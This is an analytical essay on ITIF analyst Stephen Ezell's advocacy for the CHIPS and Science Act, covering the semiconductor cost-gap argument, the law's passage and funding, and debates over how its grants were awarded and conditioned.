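# Stephen Ezell's advocacy for the CHIPS and Science Act and its implementation

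## Who Stephen Ezell is and what the CHIPS and Science Act does

Stephen Ezell is a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Since 2020 he has argued that the United States must subsidise semiconductor factories to win them back. Congress did much of what he wanted in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022. The Act provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, mostly to help companies build factories, and created a tax credit for the same purpose.

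Ezell is now ITIF's executive vice president for global innovation policy; he was a vice president when the Act passed. Chips are one of his many subjects. Of the dozen recent publications on his ITIF staff page, one is about chips (an October 2026 paper on the memory chip shortage) and five are about medicines. Before moving into policy, he earned a degree from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, worked at the NASDAQ stock market, and in 2003 co-founded Peer Insight, a consulting firm that studied innovation in service industries. The subtitle of his 2012 book *Innovation Economics*, *The Race for Global Advantage*, is a fair guide to how he sees the chip industry.

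Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and still leads it. The institute is neither clearly left-wing nor clearly right-wing. It professes "a considered faith in markets" and defends large corporations, but it also wants "limited, but smart state action" to help the industries it thinks matter most. It favours open trade as long as other governments do not rig it, for example by forcing foreign firms to hand over technology or by shutting out imports. One of its centres campaigns for "national developmentalism", meaning government policy that aims to put America's advanced industries ahead in world markets. Subsidies for chip factories fit this outlook. ITIF claims credit for two parts of the 2022 Act, a programme of regional innovation hubs and a foundation for energy innovation, but both belong to the science half of the law rather than the chip subsidies.

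Companies that benefit from those subsidies help fund ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Intel, Samsung, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Texas Instruments, Infineon, Nvidia, Qualcomm and the industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have won grants under the Act. The list also includes drug makers, film studios and telephone companies. It gives no amounts and covers only the past fiscal year, so it doesn't show how much ITIF depends on chip makers or whether the same firms were donors in 2020. ITIF says that its code of ethics protects its editorial independence. A donor's interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to check Ezell's figures against sources that the industry did not pay for. This is difficult because some of the best-known figures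 in the debate come from the industry.

### Fabs and the leading edge

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of silicon, and a fab (short for fabrication facility) is a factory that makes chips. Machines in the fab use light and chemicals to build up layers of patterns on a silicon wafer until it carries many copies of the same circuit. Workers then cut the wafer into pieces, test them and seal each one in a protective package, often at another plant in another country. Some companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, design chips and hire a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them, while others, such as Intel and Samsung, do both.

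Fabs are among the most expensive buildings in the world. In *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*, Rinehart and Kirchhoff put the cost of starting up a fab for advanced logic chips, which do the computing in phones and laptops, at $20 billion to $40 billion. The clean rooms must keep dust, temperature, humidity and pressure within narrow limits. The floor must not shake, because the machines align patterns to within nanometres (billionths of a metre). The machines that print the smallest patterns cost around $320 million each, according to Rinehart and Kirchhoff, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Even a new fab using 1990s technology costs $700 million or more.

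A company that has spent this much needs to run the plant almost continuously, but demand for chips goes through booms and busts. Building a fab is therefore a large, risky investment that depends on sales several years away. Ezell's case starts from the fact that this investment costs more in the United States than in East Asia, a difference known as the cost gap.

"Leading-edge" chips are the most advanced in production at a given time, so the cutoff keeps changing. The industry labels each generation of logic chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for members of Congress by Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), counted chips of 5 nanometres or less as leading-edge and chips above 28 nanometres as mature. Two years later the newest generation was 2 nanometres, according to ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must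 Be Extended and Broadened* (2025). Ezell usually draws the line at about 10 nanometres, which includes many more chips, so two claims about "leading-edge" capacity may not be about the same chips. Mature chips are still used in cars, kitchen appliances and weapons, and a shortage of them was largely what stopped car assembly lines in 2021.

Almost every argument for the Act includes the statistic that the United States had 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 12 percent by 2020. Ezell described the same fall in a July 2022 statement for ITIF, saying that the country had lost "nearly 70 percent" of its share. Sargent and colleagues give slightly different figures, 36 percent and 10 percent. Rinehart and Kirchhoff take their figures from a September 2020 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body on ITIF's list of donors.

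Each of these counts shows a real decline, but the figure covers all fabs on American soil, whoever owns them. It doesn't measure how American chip companies are doing, and they still made 48 percent of the world's chip sales. A country's share can also fall while its output grows, if other countries build faster. The US position was weaker in the most advanced chips, where the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts Taiwan's share at more than 90 percent.

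### From the first bills to the law

The legislation took a little over two years to pass. On 10 June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act. Cornyn admitted that, as a believer in the free market, he was uneasy with the idea, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Pay Semiconductor Makers to Compete vs China* (2020). The bill's main provision was a tax credit much more generous than the one Congress eventually passed. According to *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2020), companies would get back 40 percent of what they spent on fabs and equipment through 2024, then 30 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, and the credit would phase out in 2027. A $10 billion fund would match whatever states and cities offered to attract a fab. Peterson's *Lawmakers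 Propose Multibillion Dollar Semiconductor R&D Push* (2020) put the bill's proposed research programmes at about $15 billion in total.

On 26 June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer announced a second bill, the American Foundries Act, which relied on grants and had no tax credit among its main measures. *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2020) lists $15 billion for states to pass on to chip projects, $5 billion for plants that could make secure chips for the military and $5 billion for research. Four days later, Ezell backed both bills in *New Legislation Required to Secure U.S. Semiconductor Leadership* (2020), published in the newspaper *The Hill*.

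In July 2020 the Senate attached a version of the CHIPS bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act allowed the Commerce Department to give financial help to companies that built fabs, and required it to set up a shared research and prototyping centre, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. But Congress had provided no money and had dropped the tax credit.

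On 8 June 2021, the Senate voted 68 to 32 to pass the US Innovation and Competition Act, which centred on about $50 billion for the Commerce Department's chip programmes, according to Freking (2021), in *Senate passes bill to boost U.S. tech industry to counter rivals*. Nine days later, a bipartisan group of senators revived the tax credit in a separate bill, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act. They set the rate at 25 percent and, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Boost Domestic Manufacturing of Semiconductors* (2021), meant the credit to be permanent.

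The House did not pass its own bill, the America COMPETES Act, until 4 February 2022, and the vote was much closer, 222 to 210. The two chambers hardly differed on chips. SEMI's *House Passes CHIPS Funding; Conference with Senate Last Remaining Legislative Hurdle* (2022) noted that the House bill had the same $52 billion as the Senate's, including $39 billion for manufacturing. The bills differed on much else, and negotiators from both chambers began work on a joint text in May.

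The bill nearly failed because of a dispute that had little to do with semiconductors. On 30 June the Republican leader in the Senate, Mitch McConnell, said his party would block it for as long as Democrats pursued a large partisan budget bill. Micron and other chip makers warned they would abandon expansion plans in the United States if Congress did not act by August, and Schumer, by then the majority leader, lobbied hard. When the budget bill seemed to be collapsing, a narrower chips bill emerged that included the FABS credit, which was now temporary. Ezell called on Congress to send it to the President within a week.

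The Senate passed the bill on 27 July by 64 votes to 33. Hours later, as Rinehart and Kirchhoff recount, Schumer and Senator Joe Manchin revealed that they had agreed on a budget bill after all. The Republican leader in the House, Kevin McCarthy, vowed to stop the chips bill in response, but 24 House Republicans voted for it, and it passed on 28 July by 243 to 187.

### The sums in the Act

The press called the CHIPS and Science Act a $280 billion law. EY's *House clears $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill for President's signature, 243-187* (2022) is a typical headline. The figure combines quite different kinds of money.

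| Part of the Act | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | Appropriated; up to $6 billion of it can back as much as $75 billion in loans |
| Commerce Department research programmes | $11 billion | Appropriated |
| Military chip research, workforce training and work with allies | $2.7 billion | Appropriated |
| **Total for chips** | **$52.7 billion** | **Appropriated** |
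| 25 percent tax credit | about $24 billion | Forecast of lost tax revenue to 2031 |
| Science programmes | about $200 billion | Authorised only |

A further $1.5 billion went to wireless networks, which is why some accounts give a total of $54.2 billion. Congress reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion for mature chips. In his July 2022 statement, Ezell described the whole $39 billion as grants, which is slightly imprecise because the Commerce Department may use part of it for loans.

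The first rows differ from the last because of congressional procedure. An authorisation gives an agency the legal power to run a programme, usually with a sum that Congress thinks suitable, while an appropriation lets the agency spend. The chip programmes were authorised in January 2021 but received no money for nineteen months. The Act only authorised the science money, so later Congresses would have to vote to appropriate it and could provide less or nothing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) therefore left the $200 billion out of its total. The office expected the Act to add about $79 billion to deficits through 2031, a little over a quarter of the headline figure.

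### How a grant, a loan and a tax credit reach a company

To win a CHIPS grant, a company applies to the CHIPS Program Office in the Commerce Department, which examines the project, negotiates terms and signs a contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the department then pays in stages, as the company completes agreed milestones, to reimburse money the company has already invested. The department expected grants to cover between 5 and 15 percent of a project's cost. For ten years a recipient may not expand its production of more advanced chips in China, even with its own money. It also may not spend the grant on dividends or on buying back its shares.

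Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the chip company cannot. The lender takes less risk and can charge less interest, and the government pays nothing unless the company defaults. The federal budget counts only the government's expected lifetime loss on a loan or guarantee as its cost, so $6 billion can support $75 billion of borrowing. Those two ceilings imply an expected loss of about 8 cents on each dollar. The department can also lend directly, under the same accounting.

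Any company that builds a qualifying fab or a factory for chip-making equipment can claim the tax credit in Section 48D of the tax code, without the government having to select it. The credit is a fixed percentage of what the company spends on the building and machinery, and it can be claimed once they are in service. Because a credit is normally worth little to a firm that owes little tax, Congress let companies treat this one as tax they had already paid, so the Treasury pays them in cash any amount beyond what they owe.

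For a big project, the credit is worth more than the grant. At the original 25 percent rate, a company with $20 billion of qualifying spending would get $5 billion from the credit, compared with an expected grant of $1 billion to $3 billion. The credit also has no fixed budget. The $24 billion was a forecast of its cost, based on how much companies would build before it expired, and CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion* estimated that a permanent credit would probably cost more than twice as much. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025 but kept the original deadline, so companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

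## The case for subsidies, 2020 to July 2022

In his first article on the subject, published in *The Hill* in June 2020, Ezell backed the two Senate bills but wanted the government to support more than factories. Most of his proposals concerned research and skills. He argued that the government should share the cost of companies' research, bring companies together to develop new manufacturing methods, and invest in workers and infrastructure.

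In *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, published that September, Ezell (2020) argued that making chips had become too expensive and complicated for any one country. Only five companies still worked at the leading edge, down from almost 30 two decades earlier. ASML's most advanced printing machines need lenses from Germany and a light source from California. Self-sufficiency, he wrote, "cannot and should not be the goal". He wanted allied countries to pool research money, coordinate their export controls and press for tighter World Trade Organization (WTO) limits on subsidies. Yet he also backed $10 billion to $15 billion in federal grants for American chip factories.

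These positions are compatible, because a country can want more fabs without wanting to make every chip it uses. Making every chip would also cost far more. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021) that meeting all American demand from American fabs would take more than $400 billion in incentives. The bills offered a small fraction of that, and foreign companies such as TSMC could apply.

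The grants are harder to reconcile with what Ezell wrote about subsidies in general. He listed "subsidizing industries" among the policies by which countries harm one another and damage the world economy, and a fab that American money draws to Arizona may be one that Taiwan or South Korea doesn't get. Yet he described the grants in the CHIPS bill as consistent with WTO rules and denied that they were corporate handouts. He explained the difference in 2022, in an argument about China.

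### The cost-gap argument

By January 2022 Ezell's case rested mainly on cost. He set it out in ITIF's *Why America Needs Semiconductor Legislation to Bolster Its Economic and National Security* (2022), an article he later cited under his own name. It has four steps:

1. Chip companies can build their next fab in any of several countries, and governments compete to attract them.
2. Over ten years, a fab costs 25 to 50 percent more to build and run in the United States than elsewhere.
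3. Foreign government incentives account for 40 to 70 percent of that gap.
4. Companies will therefore keep building abroad, and the American share will keep shrinking, unless Washington pays too.

The third step matters most politically. If much of the gap comes from other governments' money, Ezell can say that the subsidy would "level the playing field" rather than just prop up an expensive location, as it would if the whole gap came from wages and construction costs.

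Both sets of percentages come from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Two of the four authors worked for BCG and two for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members would be among the main beneficiaries of the subsidies. The study disclaims any policy recommendations, but SIA's *Summary of Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing Report* (2020) called it a "joint report" and used it to urge Congress to act at once. ITIF's January article credited the numbers to BCG alone, though the notes to Ezell's (2022) March comments to the Commerce Department do name SIA.

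Varas and colleagues estimated what three hypothetical new fabs, one each for advanced logic, memory and analog chips, would cost in several countries. They added the initial investment to ten years of running costs and subtracted government incentives. They found that an American fab would cost 25 to 30 percent more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and up to 50 percent more than one in China. Labour and utilities accounted for 15 to 40 percent of the difference, capital costs such as construction for another 15 to 20 percent, and government incentives for the rest.

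ITIF's phrase "other locations" makes the cost gap sound more general than it was. In the study's comparison, fabs in Germany and Japan cost within about 1 percent of American ones, while the United States was more expensive than a handful of Asian countries.

The estimates are also little help in predicting how companies respond to a subsidy, so Varas and colleagues used a survey in which six companies rated possible locations. The United States did well on three of the five factors that mattered most (existing operations nearby, skilled workers and protection of intellectual property) and badly on labour costs and incentives. The researchers therefore assumed that companies would accept an American fab that cost 5 to 10 percent more than an Asian one. On that assumption, they forecast that a $50 billion programme would produce 19 new American fabs in ten years instead of nine, and give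 the country 13 or 14 percent of world capacity in 2030 instead of 10.

The forecast rests on a much bigger assumption, stated in a footnote, that the money would go only to fabs "that otherwise would not have been built in the US". That works out at $5 billion for each of the ten extra fabs. If the same money were spread over all 19, each would get about $2.6 billion, which may be too little to bring in the ten. Congress cannot easily tell which fabs would be built without subsidies, and a tax credit open to every qualifying project would go to those fabs too.

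### An illustrative fab

For example, suppose a fab costs $20 billion over ten years in an Asian country, after that country's incentives, and 30 percent more in the United States. The American fab costs $26 billion, so the gap is $6 billion. Foreign incentives account for 40 to 70 percent of the gap, or $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion comes from differences in costs such as wages and construction.

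If $12 billion of the American spending qualifies for a 25 percent tax credit, the company gets back $3 billion, half the gap, and the American fab is still 15 percent more expensive. A grant worth 5 to 15 percent of the $12 billion would add $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion and cut the difference to between 6 and 12 percent. That is close to the 5 to 10 percent that Varas and colleagues thought companies would accept. If their figures are right, the credit and the grants together were about the right size, and neither would have been enough alone.

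The example does not account for timing. A dollar of credit received soon after construction is worth more than a dollar saved on wages nine years later. The example also assumes that cost determines where companies build fabs.

Rinehart and Kirchhoff's paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity put more weight on the industry's reorganisation. To avoid the cost and risk of owning fabs, American firms handed manufacturing to specialists such as TSMC. Those specialists learn by doing and prefer to build new fabs beside old ones, where their experienced engineers already work. Varas and colleagues' figures fit this account, with only 7 percent of contract manufacturers' capacity in the United States, compared with 14 percent for companies that design and make their own chips.

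In 2020, Ezell had described much the same history as a success. Japanese companies kept most of their fabrication at home and lost ground, he wrote, while American ones used Taiwanese manufacturers and held about half the world market. He added that this was no reason to avoid incentives for domestic production. That is fair, but his account weakens the claim that foreign subsidies explain the decline. If engineers and suppliers cluster around existing fabs, an American subsidy has to overcome that pull as well as the cost gap. It may also achieve more than one would expect from the cost figures, because a new cluster in Arizona or Texas would attract later fabs in the same way.

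### Handouts to rich companies

Senator Bernie Sanders thought the subsidies would go to companies that did not need them. In *Let's rebuild the US microchip industry* (2022), he called the plan "crony capitalism", with the public taking the risks and the companies keeping the profits. Fiscal conservatives also disliked the plan, and Fortune's *A semiconductor bill has done the (almost) impossible* (2022) treated their alliance with Sanders as remarkable.

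ITIF replied that the companies' wealth was irrelevant. Intel could afford to build a fab in Ohio, but it could also afford to build one somewhere cheaper, and the subsidy was meant to influence that choice. This is a good answer to the complaint that rich firms don't need help, but it leaves open how much of the money would pay for fabs that companies would have built in the United States anyway.

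ITIF cited Samsung's and Intel's choices of sites as evidence that incentives work. Samsung had chosen Taylor, Texas, for a $17 billion fab after local governments offered property tax breaks of more than 90 percent for the first ten years. Intel had picked a site near Columbus, Ohio, instead of 40 other American locations. But Intel's choice involved competition between American towns, and both companies announced their plans before Congress had provided any money.

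In support of the subsidies, *Pass the Chips Please*, from the office of Representative Michael McCaul, quoted a Taiwanese official who said that TSMC had started building in Arizona because it trusted Congress to pass the bill. Nobody could tell in 2022 whether this was true, and any company hoping for a subsidy would want Congress to believe it. The Washington Examiner's *CHIPS Act distracts from bigger China challenge* (2022) expressed scepticism about chip makers that suddenly brought up plans to invest abroad.

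### Matching China

On 2 February 2022 Ezell answered a *Washington Post* opinion article which argued that America could not match Chinese spending and "should not try", and that China would waste much of its chip money anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *The Real Problem With CHIPS Subsidies* took the waste argument further, suggesting that America should encourage China to waste as much as possible, as Ronald Reagan had done with the Soviet Union in the arms race.

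Ezell (2022), in *Incentives Essential to Ensuring America Possesses a Leading Semiconductor Industry*, replied that China was the wrong comparison. Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also paid companies to build fabs, and America was competing with all of them. He also thought Chinese subsidies were different in kind. China used public money to create chip companies from nothing and to keep alive others that would fail in an open market, whereas established companies would compete for the American grants, which would go towards factories. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-controlled firm, received $24 billion in government funding to launch its first factory in Wuhan. Citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ezell wrote that state subsidies had supplied 40 percent of the revenue of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, between 2014 and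 2018.

The distinction is real, since starting a state-backed rival does more damage to existing producers than helping an existing producer move. But it doesn't fully support Ezell's argument, because China also helps existing producers move there. According to Varas and colleagues, foreign companies owned 75 percent of the chipmaking capacity in China, and many of the Chinese incentives were open to them, although the best terms often required them to share technology. Those incentives work much as the CHIPS grants do, and they are part of the cost gap that Ezell wanted to close.

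Ezell and his opponents disagreed less about the money than it seemed. If the hypothetical fab faced a 50 percent cost gap with China, the difference would be $10 billion, and the same credit and grant would leave the American fab at least a quarter more expensive. The bill was never going to match China dollar for dollar, but at best it could make America competitive with Taiwan and South Korea. Ezell's reply therefore works better as an argument about those two countries.

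### Whether it matters where chips are made

Other critics said American companies could simply buy chips from whoever made them best. ITIF answered with arguments of unequal strength about jobs, exports, protection against shortages and national security.

The jobs pay an average of $80,000 a year, 57 percent more than the $51,000 average for all American jobs. (ITIF mistakenly put the difference at almost 40 percent.) But they are very expensive to create. Varas and colleagues expected the 19 fabs in their $50 billion scenario to employ about 70,000 people directly, which comes to roughly $700,000 of subsidy per job, even counting jobs at the nine that needed no subsidy.

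ITIF used the chip shortage to argue for subsidies, blaming it for cutting as much as 1 percent from economic growth in 2021. It admitted that new fabs would take two to three years to open and so could not end that shortage. The shortage was also largely of mature chips, which were to get only a small part of the manufacturing money.

National security is the best of the four arguments. ITIF wrote that Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips and South Korea the other 8 percent, so a Chinese attack or blockade could cut off nearly all of them. Its article included an estimate that losing Taiwan's chips for a year would cost electronics makers alone $500 billion. Researchers outside the industry shared this concern. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that dependence on Taiwan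 and China for logic chips threatened American security.

ITIF applied the 92 percent figure to chips of "10 nanometers (nm) or below", but Varas and colleagues had given Taiwan 47 percent of capacity in that group in 2020 and the United States 28 percent. In his March comments, Ezell attributed the figure to BCG and SIA's 2021 study and applied it to logic chips *below* 10 nanometres. The cutoff probably explains most of the gap between 92 and 47 percent, because Intel was making 10-nanometre chips but had fallen behind schedule on 7. The United States was not making the newest chips, but it was only one generation behind.

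Even so, the danger of relying on Taiwan is a reason to have fabs outside Taiwan, and Japan or Germany might serve as well as the United States. CSIS's *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry* called working with allies "by far the best path". Ezell had said in 2020 that spreading production across countries helped the industry survive earthquakes and the pandemic. To argue for American fabs in particular, he also has to claim that supplies from an ally are less dependable in a crisis than supplies at home. That is plausible for chips used in weapons, but less obviously so for chips used in phones.

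### Loans and warrants

Sanders wanted the public to share in the profits if it was going to pay. Naked Capitalism's *Sanders Opposes America COMPETES Act Over Billions in ‘Corporate Welfare’* (2022) describes his amendment, which would have denied aid to any chip company that refused to give the government shares or warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises. In June, lawmakers asked for warrants or shares "to the extent possible", along with a ban on share buybacks, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022).

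ITIF had already rejected loans and warrants in January, and Ezell repeated the reasoning in March. They suited the 2008 rescue of the car industry, he argued, because car companies were running out of cash. Chip makers had plenty of cash and needed a reason to spend it in America, so a package of loans or warrants would be "next to worthless".

This is right for a loan at the market rate, because a rich company can already borrow at that rate and the loan does nothing about the cost gap. But a $10 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate saves the borrower $200 million a year, and Ezell's own March comments list low-cost loans among South Korea's incentives.

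ITIF also argued against something Sanders hadn't proposed, which was offering warrants instead of grants. He wanted warrants attached to the grants. If a company receives $3 billion and hands over warrants worth $500 million, its shareholders are still $2.5 billion better off, so the grant remains an incentive, though a smaller one.

Ezell could have made the better argument that if $3 billion is the least that will bring the fab to America, taking back $500 million loses the fab. But if the company would have come for $2 billion, or for nothing, the warrant recovers public money with little risk of losing it. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the government was overpaying, which neither side knew. The same disagreement returned in 2025, when the US government took a stake in Intel.

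### A race without an end

Every government can use the cost-gap argument. If the $3 billion credit works and South Korea responds with $3 billion of its own, the original gap returns, both governments have spent the money, and each has the same reason to spend more. Senator Mitt Romney argued, as quoted by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, that America had to "join the club" of countries that subsidise chips, but he did not say what would happen when the other countries raised their subsidies.

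Zhou (2022), in *Competing With China*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, thought that the Act would start a worldwide race, flood the market with chips and push down prices for everyone. American companies, which worry about quarterly earnings, might then be slower to keep expanding than Asian ones, which tolerate low profits for longer. The American money was also not large by the industry's standards, since TSMC alone planned to invest more than $40 billion in 2022.

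Varas and colleagues thought there was little risk of a glut because any company could apply for the incentives and the new fabs would be commercially viable. Even if both were true, governments could still outbid one another.

Ezell had offered a partial answer in 2020, when he called for stricter WTO rules on subsidies and warned that companies would cut research and investment if governments heavily subsidized their competitors. But rules strong enough to restrain South Korea or China would probably restrain the United States too, and he did not return to the idea in his articles of January and February 2022.

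Ezell argued for subsidies on grounds of both security and market share, but only the security argument implies a limit to the subsidy race. Once American fabs can supply the armed forces and other critical users through a crisis, the government can stop subsidizing them, and Varas and colleagues thought that 19 new fabs would more than cover defence and aerospace. Trying to win back a share of the world market has no such limit, because each country's gain is another's loss.

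### Research, talent and the last push

In March, Ezell responded to a Commerce Department request for advice on how to run the programmes, returning to the themes of his first article. The federal government had spent $1.7 billion on core semiconductor research in 2019, while companies spent about $40 billion. He supported the bills' $10.5 billion for research over five years and had specific ideas about how to spend it.

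Ezell wanted $2 billion for the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC). Large fabs expect orders in the millions, so start-ups struggle to get small batches of new designs made, and the centre would give them a way to do so. Companies would share the cost, with cheaper membership for small firms, and firms from allied countries could join if those countries opened their own programmes to Americans. His model was SEMATECH, a government-industry consortium founded in 1987, when American chip makers were losing to Japan. As evidence of its success, he cited a National Academies finding that industry "widely perceived" it to have had a significant effect, which is encouraging but doesn't measure what the money achieved.

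Ezell asked for another $2.5 billion for an advanced packaging institute. American companies had moved packaging to Southeast Asia when it was cheap, routine work, but it had become part of chip design as engineers began combining several chips in one package. He also wanted an equally large share of the research money to go to long-range projects, such as a desktop machine that could make small batches of chips without a billion-dollar fab.

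On talent, he proposed giving green cards to foreign graduates in science and engineering, creating a $20 million annual fund for 1,000 more doctoral students, and doubling the $75 million federal programme that trains technicians at community colleges. Foreign students made up 81 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering, so immigration rules directly affected the supply of chip engineers. Some of his other evidence, such as a forecast shortage of 400,000 computing graduates, was less relevant to staffing fabs.

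Research money is easier to justify than factory subsidies because several companies and countries can use the same discovery, so one country's spending doesn't have to come at another's expense. ITIF noted in January that almost everyone in Congress supported the research funding in the legislation.

Ezell wanted the first grants to go to "shovel-ready" projects, meaning those prepared to start building at once. This would produce fabs quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the cost-gap argument, because a company that already has a site, plans and permits is also the most likely to build without help.

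In his July call for quick passage, which ITIF published, Ezell said the money would "level the global playing field" and "restore domestic production of a critical technology". He did not mention allies or limits on subsidies in the statement.

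## How the grants should be awarded, August 2022 to 2025

Once the Act had passed, the Commerce Department had to decide which companies would get grants and what conditions to attach. Ezell answered its request for advice in November 2022, in ITIF's *Implementation of the CHIPS Incentives Program*. He thought the department overestimated its bargaining power in many of its questions. Because chip companies could build elsewhere, he argued, the United States had become a "price taker" that had to match what other countries paid. In his view, each condition made a grant less attractive, and the department should concentrate on narrowing the cost gap with other countries.

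On 17 February 2023, ITIF's *How the Commerce Department Can Implement CHIPS for Maximum Impact* repeated much of this and added a payment schedule. Eleven days later, the department published its own rules in *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that houses the CHIPS Program Office. The department agreed with Ezell about where most of the money should go but wanted much more in return.

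### Large fabs, and grants instead of loans

Ezell wanted the "vast majority" of the money to go to the largest fabs. American fabs were on average about half the size of Asian ones, and he expected suppliers to set up near big fabs. ITIF added that a company should get as much for two fabs on one site as for two fabs in different states. The funding notice favoured large projects and treated each fab on a site as a separate project, so the usual limit of $3 billion per project applied to each fab rather than to the whole site. By July 2025 TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung had won 84 percent of the grants and loans, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

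Ezell later emphasised suppliers more. In a June 2023 statement published in ITIF's *New Supply Chain NOFO Could Help the US Stay Ahead*, he called the early focus on fabs "admirable" but said the programme also had to include makers of chemicals and tools.

He still opposed loans for big chip makers but would have kept them for smaller suppliers that struggled to borrow. By July 2025, the department had lent only $5.5 billion of a possible $75 billion, all of it to TSMC and SK Hynix, both big chip makers. The notice offered below-market interest rates, so these loans included some subsidy.

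### Almost a reverse auction

Ezell wanted the department to choose projects "almost like a reverse auction", in which sellers compete by asking for less money. It would favour companies that would invest the most for the smallest grant. Suppose two companies each offer to build a $20 billion fab, one for a grant of $3 billion and the other for $1.5 billion. The department accepts the second offer and has $1.5 billion left for another project. It does not need to know how much either company needs, because a company that asks for too much risks losing to its rival.

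In an auction, a company that would build in America anyway doesn't need the grant, so it could underbid a rival that would otherwise go to Taiwan. The department would then pay for a fab it would have got for nothing. Ezell proposed checking whether each applicant had real opportunities abroad. The funding notice similarly required applicants to show that the grant would lead to additional investment. An auction would also have had few bidders, because so few companies are at the leading edge.

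The department instead negotiated with each company. In Statecraft's interview *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, three founding members of the CHIPS Program Office explain that officials estimated the rate of return a company would need before it would build, then tried to offer just enough to reach it. The leading-edge companies asked for at least $70 billion and got about $25 billion. That suggests tough bargaining, but the companies may have inflated their requests, so they might have accepted less.

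Both methods conflict with another ITIF proposal, that the department should not cut a company's grant because the company would also get the tax credit. ITIF argued that companies needed both and could only estimate the credit until they filed their taxes. But if a fab needs $4 billion of help and the credit provides $3 billion, a grant of $1 billion is enough. Companies in a reverse auction would subtract the credit themselves when deciding how low to bid. The department did count the credit when it set grants.

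### Profits, buybacks and China

The funding notice required any company that received more than $150 million to share unexpectedly high profits with the government, up to 75 percent of its grant. Ezell had objected to an earlier document that warned against "outsized" returns. He wrote that a very profitable fab would be good for workers and tax revenue, and was unlikely anyway, since a fab that profitable would not need a subsidy. In February 2024, ITIF's *The CHIPS Program Office Needs to Think Like Economic Developers, Not Bankers* added that companies could not forecast profits reliably and would worry about the government taking money back years later.

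Ezell's point that high profits are unlikely supports the rule, because companies then lose little by agreeing to share them. A company that does earn high profits probably could have managed with a smaller grant.

The rule was also meant to make companies forecast their profits more honestly. A company that wants a bigger grant has a reason to forecast low profits, but if its forecast is too low, it is more likely to pass the agreed threshold and owe the government money. GAO found profit-sharing agreements on 27 of 40 projects, with a median share of 22 percent. At that rate, a company with a $1 billion grant whose profits were $2 billion above the threshold would pay back $440 million. However, the department set the thresholds so far above the forecasts that it did not expect to collect anything, so a company could considerably understate its expected profits without owing money.

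Ezell accepted that companies should not buy back shares with grant money, but thought the department should ignore what they did with their profits. ITIF argued that a ban on buybacks was pointless because companies could pay bigger dividends instead. It also said that a company with a $3 billion grant would need "every cent" for its American costs and have nothing left for shareholders. If that were true, a ban would not have affected the company. The department chose a milder rule and looked favourably on companies that promised to avoid buybacks for five years.

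Ezell also wanted the limits on recipients' expansion in China to be narrow, because broad ones might lead companies to refuse the grants and build in a third country. That is a real risk, but security was his best argument for subsidies, and a company that takes a grant and then expands in China may add to the dependence the Act was supposed to reduce.

### When to pay

ITIF proposed paying 40 percent of each grant at the start and 30 percent in each of the next two years. The government could claw back any money a company misused. Slow payment closes less of the cost gap, because a company that needs a 10 percent annual return values a dollar paid three years late at only about 75 cents. ITIF later cited a company that received about a third of its European subsidy up front and the rest over two years.

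Clawback cannot fully replace the department's system of paying by milestones. Even if the department recovers its money after a company abandons a fab, it has lost time and must find another project. The company may also have trouble repaying.

Mike Schmidt, the first employee of the CHIPS Program Office, told Statecraft that he had asked a TSMC lawyer how the American contract compared with Japan's. The lawyer said that there was no contract with Japan, and that TSMC submitted evidence of its investment and Japan paid. Schmidt suspected this was too simple. The lawyer's account supports ITIF's complaint about American paperwork, but in that account Japan also paid only after the company had invested.

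### Child care and the slow start

The best-known condition in the funding notice required any company asking for more than $150 million to submit a plan for helping its fab and construction workers get child care, for example by opening a centre nearby or subsidising places elsewhere. *CHIPS in for the Children* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the notice as one of the first to treat child care as a priority for workforce development.

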